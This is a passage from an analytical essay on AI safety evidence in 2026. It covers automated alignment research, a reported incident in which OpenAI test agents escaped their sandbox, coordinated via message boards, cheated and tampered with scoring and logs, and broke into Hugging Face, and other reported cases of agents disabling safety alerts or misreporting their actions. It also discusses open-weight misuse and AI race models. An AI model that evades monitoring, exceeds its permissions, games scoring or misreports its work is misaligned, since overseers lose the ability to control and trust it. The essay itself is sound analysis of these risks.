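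The comparison with people somewhat favors the agents. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours on an idea, and the researchers could not revise it after seeing how it worked. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so the same budget pays for many more attempts by agents.

The corrections may also have made the models worse at following precise instructions. Performance fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The experiment was too small to rule out chance in any single case, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten falls. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they reran the same method to get a better score, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the AI system that checked their plans. None of the reported methods came from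 cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying very hard to escape detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

They also had a weaker model try to correct a stronger one, which is closer to what developers would need in future. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the early Opus to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. For comparison, Meta used more than 1.4 million human judgements to train Llama 2-Chat in 2023.

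These numbers support Yudkowsky's forecast in one respect, because teaching a model a known kind of good behaviour takes little effort compared with building the model. But Sonnet did not have to do most of the difficult work, because people had already named the ten faults and built the tools to measure them. The two models were also almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability.

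In an earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model when only a weak one is available to supervise it. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the performance that would otherwise have been lost to weak supervision, while human researchers recovered 23%. The experimenters needed the correct answers to calculate those figures, and nobody would have the correct answers if a superintelligence were working on problems that people cannot solve.

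### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in that prompted Congress to act in 2026 happened during a test that OpenAI ran on its own models. The models were working as agents on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking exercises, and were supposed to have no internet access. They got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI says in its technical report that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

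OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report describe a series of earlier signs.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another on an internal service | No recorded response |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | One team noticed some of this activity |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network during a hacking test | Traced an alert to the test but advised that it need not stop |
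| 4–7 July | Overloaded the internal service until it failed | Rebuilt the service and resumed the tests |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Noticed, stopped the agents and informed Hugging Face |

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. OpenAI's staff had seen several warnings by then, but Hugging Face discovered the break-in first.

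Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the message board. The agents found a way to cheat on every exercise within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheated answers. They also tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI had limited the investigation to 7–13 July, so it did not cover the warnings of May and June.

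The days of extra hacking could not have improved the agents' scores. The agents had read a public description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version made no such check. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This fits Yudkowsky's view that an AI can be dangerous without being malicious or selfish. It also counts against McGinnis's hope, because the agents did damage without any hostility for programmers to remove.

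OpenAI traced the behaviour largely to its own training. The records showed that the research model had earned rewards for cheating and probing its surroundings, and had done both more often as training continued. Impossible exercises made this worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board. The agents hardly ever gave up, and those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join in.

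Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that breaking into the servers was "clearly unethical". Another stopped because it thought the attack was unauthorised, but resumed after a fellow agent posted "GO". These models had evidently learned which actions people would condemn, but they did not reliably act on that knowledge. Working in groups may make this worse. Anthropic reports that, in separate experiments, teams of agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

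OpenAI also argues that its normal safeguards, which it had left off to measure what the models could do, would have helped. When it later repeated the exercises with the instructions it gives its public products, the models' tendency to attack other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current monitoring, in which one AI system reads the written reasoning of another, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. These results are useful, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring after studying this very incident, so they don't show whether it would catch a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, which is harder.

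### What other reviews found

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, according to Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and entered an outside organisation's real systems. The cause was a badly configured test that should have contained only fictional targets. The three models involved behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real.

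If each incident came from a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000. A developer that examined 1,000 runs would have had a 2% chance of seeing an incident. Failures this rare are hard to find before release but likely to occur once customers run a model millions of times.

OpenAI kept finding cases of misaligned behaviour, and in September it began publishing reports on them, starting with six, according to OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists other incidents, including a break-in at Australia's public health insurance system and more than 50 occasions when agents posted users' pictures on photo-sharing sites. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal programming tasks had weakened or switched off alerts meant to warn staff of misbehaving models. It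 had no satisfying explanation, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026), and was still examining whether its models generally tend to avoid monitoring. This case is more worrying than its small consequences suggest, because most of OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat of July's events depend on monitoring.

### The model OpenAI did not release

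Alignment tests have stopped the release of at least one product. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model gave a false account of its own actions, and it was more deceptive than the model before it.

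Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains part of the reason. The new model was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing, but it was also more likely to use outside tools without asking. Customers want an agent that works around obstacles, but Jain said it was difficult to train for this without also training the model to work around missing permissions. OpenAI intends to keep the underlying model and retrain it with rewards for the right behaviour.

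The decision shows that a developer's tests can detect a decline and that the company will sometimes accept a commercial loss in response. But in August OpenAI had written that it was already building better alignment training into its next generation of models. If GPT-6.1 Astra received that training, it was not enough to prevent the decline. Keeping a model from the public also doesn't prevent accidents inside the company. For example, no customer ever used the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

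### How developers rate their own models

Developers publish ratings of how dangerous their models are. OpenAI's scheme mainly rates what a model could do in fields such as hacking and biology. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that its Astra-class models might have "cyber-critical capabilities", and on 1 September it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking, the first of its models to reach that level. The rating measures ability, so even a perfectly obedient model could receive it.

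Anthropic also estimates the chance that a model will act against its developer. In 2025 it rated the risk that Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe in this way as very low but not completely negligible. In April 2026 it said that Claude Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released but probably also posed the greatest alignment risk. Both can be true. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as great.

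A developer usually chooses the tests behind its own rating, although outsiders sometimes review the result. The ratings are also hard to prove wrong because their wording is vague. "Very low" might mean one chance in a thousand or one in a million, and that difference matters greatly when the risk is a catastrophe.

### Are the failures reassuring?

Optimists can say that engineers normally make a technology safe by fixing problems as they appear. The worst incidents of 2026 harmed companies and government agencies that could repair their systems. The incidents also revealed problems, such as agents that recruit one another, which a theorist might not have thought of. OpenAI identified several causes and changed its training, and the experiments suggest that such changes often work. If AI systems can also do much of the research, the corrections may keep pace with the models.

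Pessimists answer that all these corrections worked on systems that people could still switch off, so Yudkowsky's objection about the first fatal test still stands. If a model can detect tests, its good record is also poor evidence of how it will act when it detects no monitoring. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last one people get.

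The optimists are right about the faults that researchers can already measure, and the evidence for that has become much stronger since 2025. But their comparison with ordinary engineering requires failures to stay visible and survivable, and 2026 gave reasons to doubt that they will stay visible. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for two months before the company's leaders understood what was happening, even though the agents wrote down their plans in readable English. According to Engadget, OpenAI itself does not think the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer.

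### What evidence would count

A good test of the optimists' view would use one method on several generations of models. A developer would fix the method in advance and predict how often the next model will misbehave. Outsiders would then measure the rate of misbehaviour with tests the developer has not seen. If the rate stayed flat or fell while the models became much more capable, that would be evidence that the method's success carries over to more capable models. The evidence would be stronger if the models behaved equally well when researchers suppressed their ability to recognise a test. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their corrections survive long further training on other tasks, and developers could run that experiment now.

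The pessimists' case would be stronger if the same method worked less well on each new generation, or if a model that passed every test misbehaved when it detected no monitoring. GPT-6.1 Astra, which is more capable and less obedient than its predecessor, is one result of this kind. But one model doesn't establish a trend, and the cause may have been a poor choice of rewards that OpenAI can reverse. A failure that left no trace in the model's written reasoning would be much worse, because developers now rely on that reasoning to diagnose failures.

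Outsiders also need to know whether a fix addresses the cause of a misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs produced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the source. Without such an investigation, a fall in the measured rate of misbehaviour could mean either that the model has become safer or that it has become better at hiding it.

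Even good test results give limited assurance. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the usual calculation gives 95% confidence only that it fails less than once in about 3,300 tries. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million tests without a failure. Those tests would all have to resemble the situation that matters, which nobody can safely stage for a system able to overpower its supervisors.

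Developers may therefore have to rely on a chain in which each model helps to align a slightly stronger one, as Sonnet 5 did with Opus 4.8. If each step has a 2% chance of passing on a serious, unnoticed flaw, the chance of this happening at least once in twenty steps is about 33%. Later models might find flaws that earlier ones missed, which would lower that figure, but they might also inherit those flaws and not report them.

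## Do open models spread protection or danger?

Much of the research on correcting AI models depends on open weights. Chen and colleagues' agents could retrain ten faulty models because the developers had published them. People who want a published model to behave worse can retrain it too. Whether publication makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on what it allows attackers and defenders to do that they otherwise could not.

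### What publication changes

A developer that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own computers, so it can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that publishing the weights ends this control, because the developer cannot recall the copies and normally cannot see how people use them. Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a modest amount of further training can remove the refusals and leave the model's abilities intact.

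Publishing a model also has large benefits. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can study the model's internal workings and repeat one another's experiments on a version that will stay available. An outsider who finds a fault can publish a corrected copy, though nobody has to switch to it.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, closed models and other existing tools. An open model that repeats facts from Wikipedia about a dangerous virus adds almost no marginal risk, even if its answers look alarming.

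To estimate marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues propose that an analyst name the likely attackers, describe the existing danger and defences, look for evidence that the model adds to the danger, ask how easily people could build new defences, and state every assumption. The team checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left out part of this analysis. They thought open models added little to the danger from automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI too. But they thought the models added a lot to the danger from fake sexual images, because people without any skill could now make them of a particular person.

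The rating depends heavily on the comparison. If a developer compares its model only with the best open model already available, one careless release makes every later model of similar ability look harmless. And if each new model raises the danger by 5% over the last, fifteen releases will roughly double it, though no single release looks important. Developers could agree on an absolute limit to prevent this, but it would work only if everyone able to reach it respected it, because once one company has published a dangerous model, the others protect hardly anyone by holding back.

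Many developers do not even measure the marginal risk. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most evaluations still fail to compare a model systematically with existing tools. Even such a comparison would cover only the model as it was on release day, and people can make it more dangerous afterwards.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to account for changes that others might make to the model after release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They first trained the model to refuse almost no unsafe requests. Then they trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

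The biology version improved considerably, mostly because it no longer refused and could search the web. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the rest. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about as well as o3 and three to five points above an open model from DeepSeek. The hacking version hardly improved. Neither it nor o3 could complete an attack on any of the simulated networks without hints.

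OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety group reviewed these tests and concluded that even the retrained model stayed below the level OpenAI calls High. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but it chose a much harder test than asking the finished model dangerous questions and counting the refusals. A real attacker might do better, since Wallace's team used fairly small sets of training examples and simple software tools. The team also did not retrain the rival open models, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. The comparison with o3 covers only ability, and doesn't account for OpenAI being able to cut off somebody who misuses o3 but not somebody running their own copy of gpt-oss.

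Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. Developers would then need some protection that survives retraining.

### Leaving dangerous material out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested one such protection, which was to remove texts about dangerous biology before training so that the model would never learn the material. A simple program searched every document for suspicious terms, and in the strictest version the team dropped every document it flagged, 8% to 9% of the total. They trained several models from scratch, some on all the documents and others on the filtered collection. The second group knew much less about hazardous biology and did about as well as the first on unrelated subjects.

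The team then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with other protections, which earlier researchers had usually undone within a few hundred steps. But each attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, a tiny fraction of the budget Wallace's team imagined, so the experiment does not show how well a filtered model would resist a rich attacker.

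Filtering also did not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gave it, for instance through a search tool. A second technique helped, but none of the protections withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it documents containing that information. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone with such a tool could read the documents directly, so the model might add little to the danger.

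Partial filtering may achieve less. OpenAI removed about half of certain biology texts from gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did as well in biology as a comparable model without the cut. Filtering also suits facts better than skills. A developer can leave out papers about particular viruses and still have a useful general assistant, but a model trained without what a hacker knows would not be good at programming. O'Brien's models were also small and far from the best of their time, so somebody needs to repeat the experiment on a large one.

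### A trial in a real laboratory

Tests of knowledge may exaggerate the danger, because an attacker in biology has to do practical work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that advanced models scored up to 60% above AISI's expert baseline on questions about chemistry and biology. Those scores don't show whether a model could help someone grow a virus.

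Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest test so far of how much AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading closed models with their safety filters off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus.

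The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did, so AI gave no detectable advantage. There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the other group, and people with AI tended to get further through each task. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

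This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. So few people finished that the trial would have missed a true doubling of the odds nearly two times in three. It also did not include trained biologists, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes. On the other hand, the researchers provided materials and a laboratory, which real attackers would have to find themselves. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Models have improved a great deal since, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

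### How far open models trail

Open models usually reach a given ability some months after the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated the average delay at three months in October 2025, using an index that combines many tests of general ability, and at four months in May 2026. The true delay may be longer. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show. One possible reason is that developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen.

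In July 2026, AISI measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones at hacking. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open model at the time was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 separate hacking tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In longer exercises, such as a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models appeared to be catching up.

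Newer results make that less certain. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at attacking software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 16 October result that puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind in hacking. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the gap may not have widened. Four to seven months is a reasonable estimate for hacking, and nobody has measured the delay in biology as carefully.

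### What a four-month lead allows in software

The delay matters most if defenders get the best closed models early. Anthropic and OpenAI considered the hacking abilities of some models too dangerous to offer everyone, so in 2026 they gave access to selected organisations through programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, received Anthropic's Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

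At its old pace of about 30 a month, Mozilla would have fixed only 120 of those bugs in four months. An open model of similar ability might then have helped attackers find the other 300. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla needed one month, which left users three months to install the new version. That is plenty for browsers, which usually update themselves, but other software updates much more slowly. The table assumes that the maker finds and fixes the flaws in the first month, and that the same share of the still-unprotected machines then gets the update each week.

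| Time for half of the unprotected machines to get the update | Still unprotected after a four-month lead | Still unprotected after a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1% | Almost none |
| One month | 13% | 2% |
| Three months | 50% | 25% |
| One year | 84% | 71% |

A modern browser belongs near the top of the table, and much hospital and factory equipment belongs near the bottom. Even a seven-month lead does little to protect the machines that are slowest to get updates. The blog post *a year to fix security* argues that AI can now find and repair flaws fast enough, and that the hard part is getting the repairs onto people's machines.

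Repairs can also help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model from April, 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built working attacks from eight of them without human help. In October, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3, an open model, could do similar work. It turned fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers therefore do not need to wait for an open model that can find the flaws itself. Software makers can withhold a fix until the update is ready, but they cannot make users such as hospitals install it.

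Z.ai also tried a form of staged release. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while approved security companies evaluated the model. Two weeks is enough time to find many flaws. Anthropic found 22 in two weeks using Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier project with Mozilla. But fixing every flaw and getting the fixes to users usually takes longer. A longer delay would have been more useful, though it would also have given other companies time to publish first.

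### Who gains more from an open model?

Defenders gain from open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during July's break-in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that defences which stop one attack can stop millions more. Open models can also help defenders who are left out of the closed programmes, such as a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of software.

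Open models are also cheap. At the prices AISI used, $1,000 would pay for about 12 long hacking exercises with Claude Opus 4.6, 22 with GLM-5.2, or 840 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far in each. A volunteer could afford to check a program every night. But an attacker could run the same searches against many programs, and needs to find only one serious flaw that a program's maker has missed.

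Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI thinks Delangue's claim is overstated, because a gang that extorts money from hospitals can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot. His objection is strong for hospitals but weaker for Hugging Face, whose engineers can rebuild a system in days. Open models therefore probably help skilled defenders and may leave slow ones worse off.

Researchers have not measured open models' overall effect on crime. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws. By June 2026, a security consultant had found hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could misuse GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These discussions show interest, but a count of successful attacks would be much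 better evidence. Kapoor's low rating for 2024 assumed that defenders would keep better tools and use them. They still have better tools, but many do not use them quickly enough.

### Why biology is different

A four-month lead is worth much less in biology than in software. A software maker can use a model to find flaws in its program and then fix them. Because a health ministry cannot find and fix the flaws in people's immune systems this way, it would have to guess which of many possible diseases an attacker might choose, then develop and test a separate defence against each.

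The Covid-19 vaccines show how long one such defence takes when governments hurry. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. The first volunteer received Moderna's experimental vaccine on 16 March, but Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine only on 2 December, nearly 11 months after the sequence appeared. A year later, little more than half of the world's people had received a dose. Trials and manufacturing took most of the time, while the design stage, which AI might shorten, took only weeks.

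Governments and vaccine researchers have since set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even a vaccine developed that quickly would be ready within a four-month lead only if defenders knew what the threat was at the start. If they learned of it from an outbreak of ten cases, and cases doubled every week, there would be about 200,000 by the hundredth day. Public health measures would slow the spread, but factories would still have to make billions of doses.

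Defenders could make better use of four months by making the attacker's work harder. Companies that make DNA to order can improve the software that flags dangerous requests, and governments can buy masks and existing medicines. Cleaner indoor air, which Buterin recommends, would protect against many diseases at once, but refitting schools and offices takes years.

Attackers in biology are slow too, as Hong's trial shows, but this delay gives less protection when a model is open, because nobody can recall it. An attacker who needs three years to learn the laboratory work will still have the model afterward, perhaps with better tools around it. If a closed model turns out to help attackers more than its developer expected, the developer can add restrictions or withdraw it the same day.

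The difference between the fields suggests that developers should make separate decisions about openness for different kinds of knowledge. O'Brien's method would let them publish a model for general use that leaves out the most dangerous biology, while approved scientists could use a separate closed model. This would inconvenience some researchers, but that seems acceptable where a single mistake could kill millions, provided the filtering works on large models.

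### Much stronger models

None of these studies shows that an open model published so far has made a catastrophe much more likely. The models in them still needed a capable person to do most of the work. In the laboratory trial, for instance, people had to handle the cells themselves. Hong and colleagues mention that future models could connect to tools that automate laboratory work. A novice with such tools would no longer need much of the skill the participants lacked.

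Faster progress could also make a lead less useful. Better AI can find flaws sooner, but patients must still wait for clinical trials, and hospitals for a safe time to switch off their equipment. If open models reached a dangerous level in two months rather than four, defenders would lose two months that a better model could not make up for. AISI says its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. If an open model did make such a jump, defenders would have no lead.

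Kapoor and colleagues also apply the term "marginal risk" only to deliberate misuse, setting aside the possibility that AI systems might escape human control, which they considered speculative. OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they were running on its own computers. If someone had published that model, users could have run similar agents in thousands of places, and no company could have stopped them all. If a developer gave researchers private access to a model before release, they might discover a tendency to escape control. After release, they could only warn people, and the warning would work only on those willing to stop using the model.

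A developer that is unsure about a much stronger model can offer it as a closed service first and publish the weights later, once people have seen how it behaves. It cannot do the reverse, because published weights cannot be recalled. But if a competitor publishes a similar model while the developer's is still closed, the cautious developer will have lost customers without making anyone safer.

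## Does competition make developers cut safety?

The fear of losing customers to a less cautious rival could also affect how carefully developers test their models and how fast they train new ones. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. Later papers on AI races often refer to it.

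### A model of the race

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and *m*. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *m* is large, capability matters more, and a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

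A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who succeeds, and if it is 1, each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose *n* equally careful teams are competing and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *m*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs the extra risk. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

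*s* × *e* / *m* = 1 / *n*, so *s* = *m* / (*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1.

If *m* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the risk is 80%. A team with four rivals seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness. If all five chose 0.5, a team that cut its safety by one percentage point would gain half a point from winning more often and lose only a fifth of a point from the added danger, so it would keep cutting.

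Extra teams do harm in this model by making the winner less careful. This differs from the harm done by extra cards in Yudkowsky's deck, because only one AI ever runs in the model.

### When information raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know more about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, the most capable team still wins, but it takes risks when its capability is low. If every team knows every team's capability, how safely the leader acts depends on its lead over the runner-up, so a close race is dangerous. The table applies their formulas to several cases.

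| Teams | Importance of capability (*m*) | Enmity (*e*) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. But when enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. A team that knows it is comfortably ahead has no reason to take risks, but it may take them needlessly if it can't see its rivals.

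Developers now publish test scores with almost every new model, so they are closer to the last column than to the first. They still have reasons not to hide everything. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that it also hinders public debate about the risks. Armstrong and colleagues' result also covers only knowledge of capability. No team in their model can check a rival's precautions, so the result is not a reason to oppose inspectors who report on safety.

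### What the model assumes

When enmity is 1 in the model, coming second is worth nothing. Real developers can come second and still earn billions, so they have less reason to take risks. That would change if the first company whose AI could improve itself pulled far ahead of the rest, which Yudkowsky expected and Hanson did not.

The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down. Some safety work makes a better product, since customers want AI that follows their instructions, and OpenAI lost a product launch when GPT-6.1 Astra proved deceptive. Other precautions, such as delaying a training run while engineers improve security, do slow a team down. The model further assumes that any team willing to accept the delay can make its AI completely safe. If nobody yet knows how to do that, ending the race would not be enough, though it would leave more time to learn how.

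*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out the assumption that a disaster is equally bad for every team. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the prospect of a terrible disaster does not make everyone careful in races where the winner gains a large advantage. A player who expects its rival to run the same risk faces the disaster whether it waits or not, so only the fear of coming second affects its choice.

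Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject that reasoning in *Against racing to AGI*. People who favour racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, and that its supporters overestimate what the winner would gain. Their first point is convincing when rivals can watch each other and respond, as the large American developers can. It is less convincing for a secret project, because rivals can't respond to a project they don't know about.

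### What one careful developer can achieve

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) built a newer model in which companies choose how fast to develop AI. Three developers divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research on more capable AI. They start with an AI that can do the engineering work of AI research and finish with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe.

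A common rule that served the three developers' joint interest would lengthen those 18 months to 69 and cut the risk to about 6%. Without it, the developers go faster because each hopes to win the commercial prize and takes account of only a third of the danger that faster research creates. More competitors make this worse. Two developers would put 11% of their computing power into capability research, while four would put in 95%, the most the model allows.

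If only one developer slowed to the common pace, its two rivals would cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. That is about a quarter of the benefit of a rule that binds all three.

These numbers are illustrative and do not measure real companies. The 75% is a forecasting group's judgement. Gan adjusted the strength of the contest until racing developers chose the 50% he had assumed, so the model cannot prove that anyone is racing. When he started from a 25% risk, the common rule removed 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. If the risk at full speed were below about 12%, no strength of contest could reproduce the race he assumed.

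The model gives some surprising support to openness. If every developer published every discovery immediately, nobody could get ahead, not even Scott Alexander's careless Dr. Amoral, and all of them would slow to a common pace. But a single developer could break this arrangement by keeping its best ideas private, and Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late, withhold some research and inform foreign rivals too.

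### How competition can reward caution

Companies in most industries have selfish reasons to make safe products. Customers avoid what they distrust, and courts can make a careless company pay for the harm it does. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) conclude in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition could still lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, despite these incentives. For rivals to cooperate, they argue, companies need to trust one another and to share both the gains from responsible development and the losses from carelessness. It also helps if a company loses little when a rival breaks an agreement and gains little by breaking one itself. Several of these conditions would also make the race safer in Armstrong's model. For instance, shared gains correspond to low enmity.

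*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds customers to a race model. Two developers share a market in proportion to their speed, and a careless one gets nothing if people discover its carelessness. If carelessness makes a developer three times as fast as a careful rival, it takes three quarters of the market instead of half, so carelessness raises its expected share only if the chance of exposure is below one in three. That calculation leaves out the cost of precautions and the prize for finishing first, both of which make carelessness more tempting.

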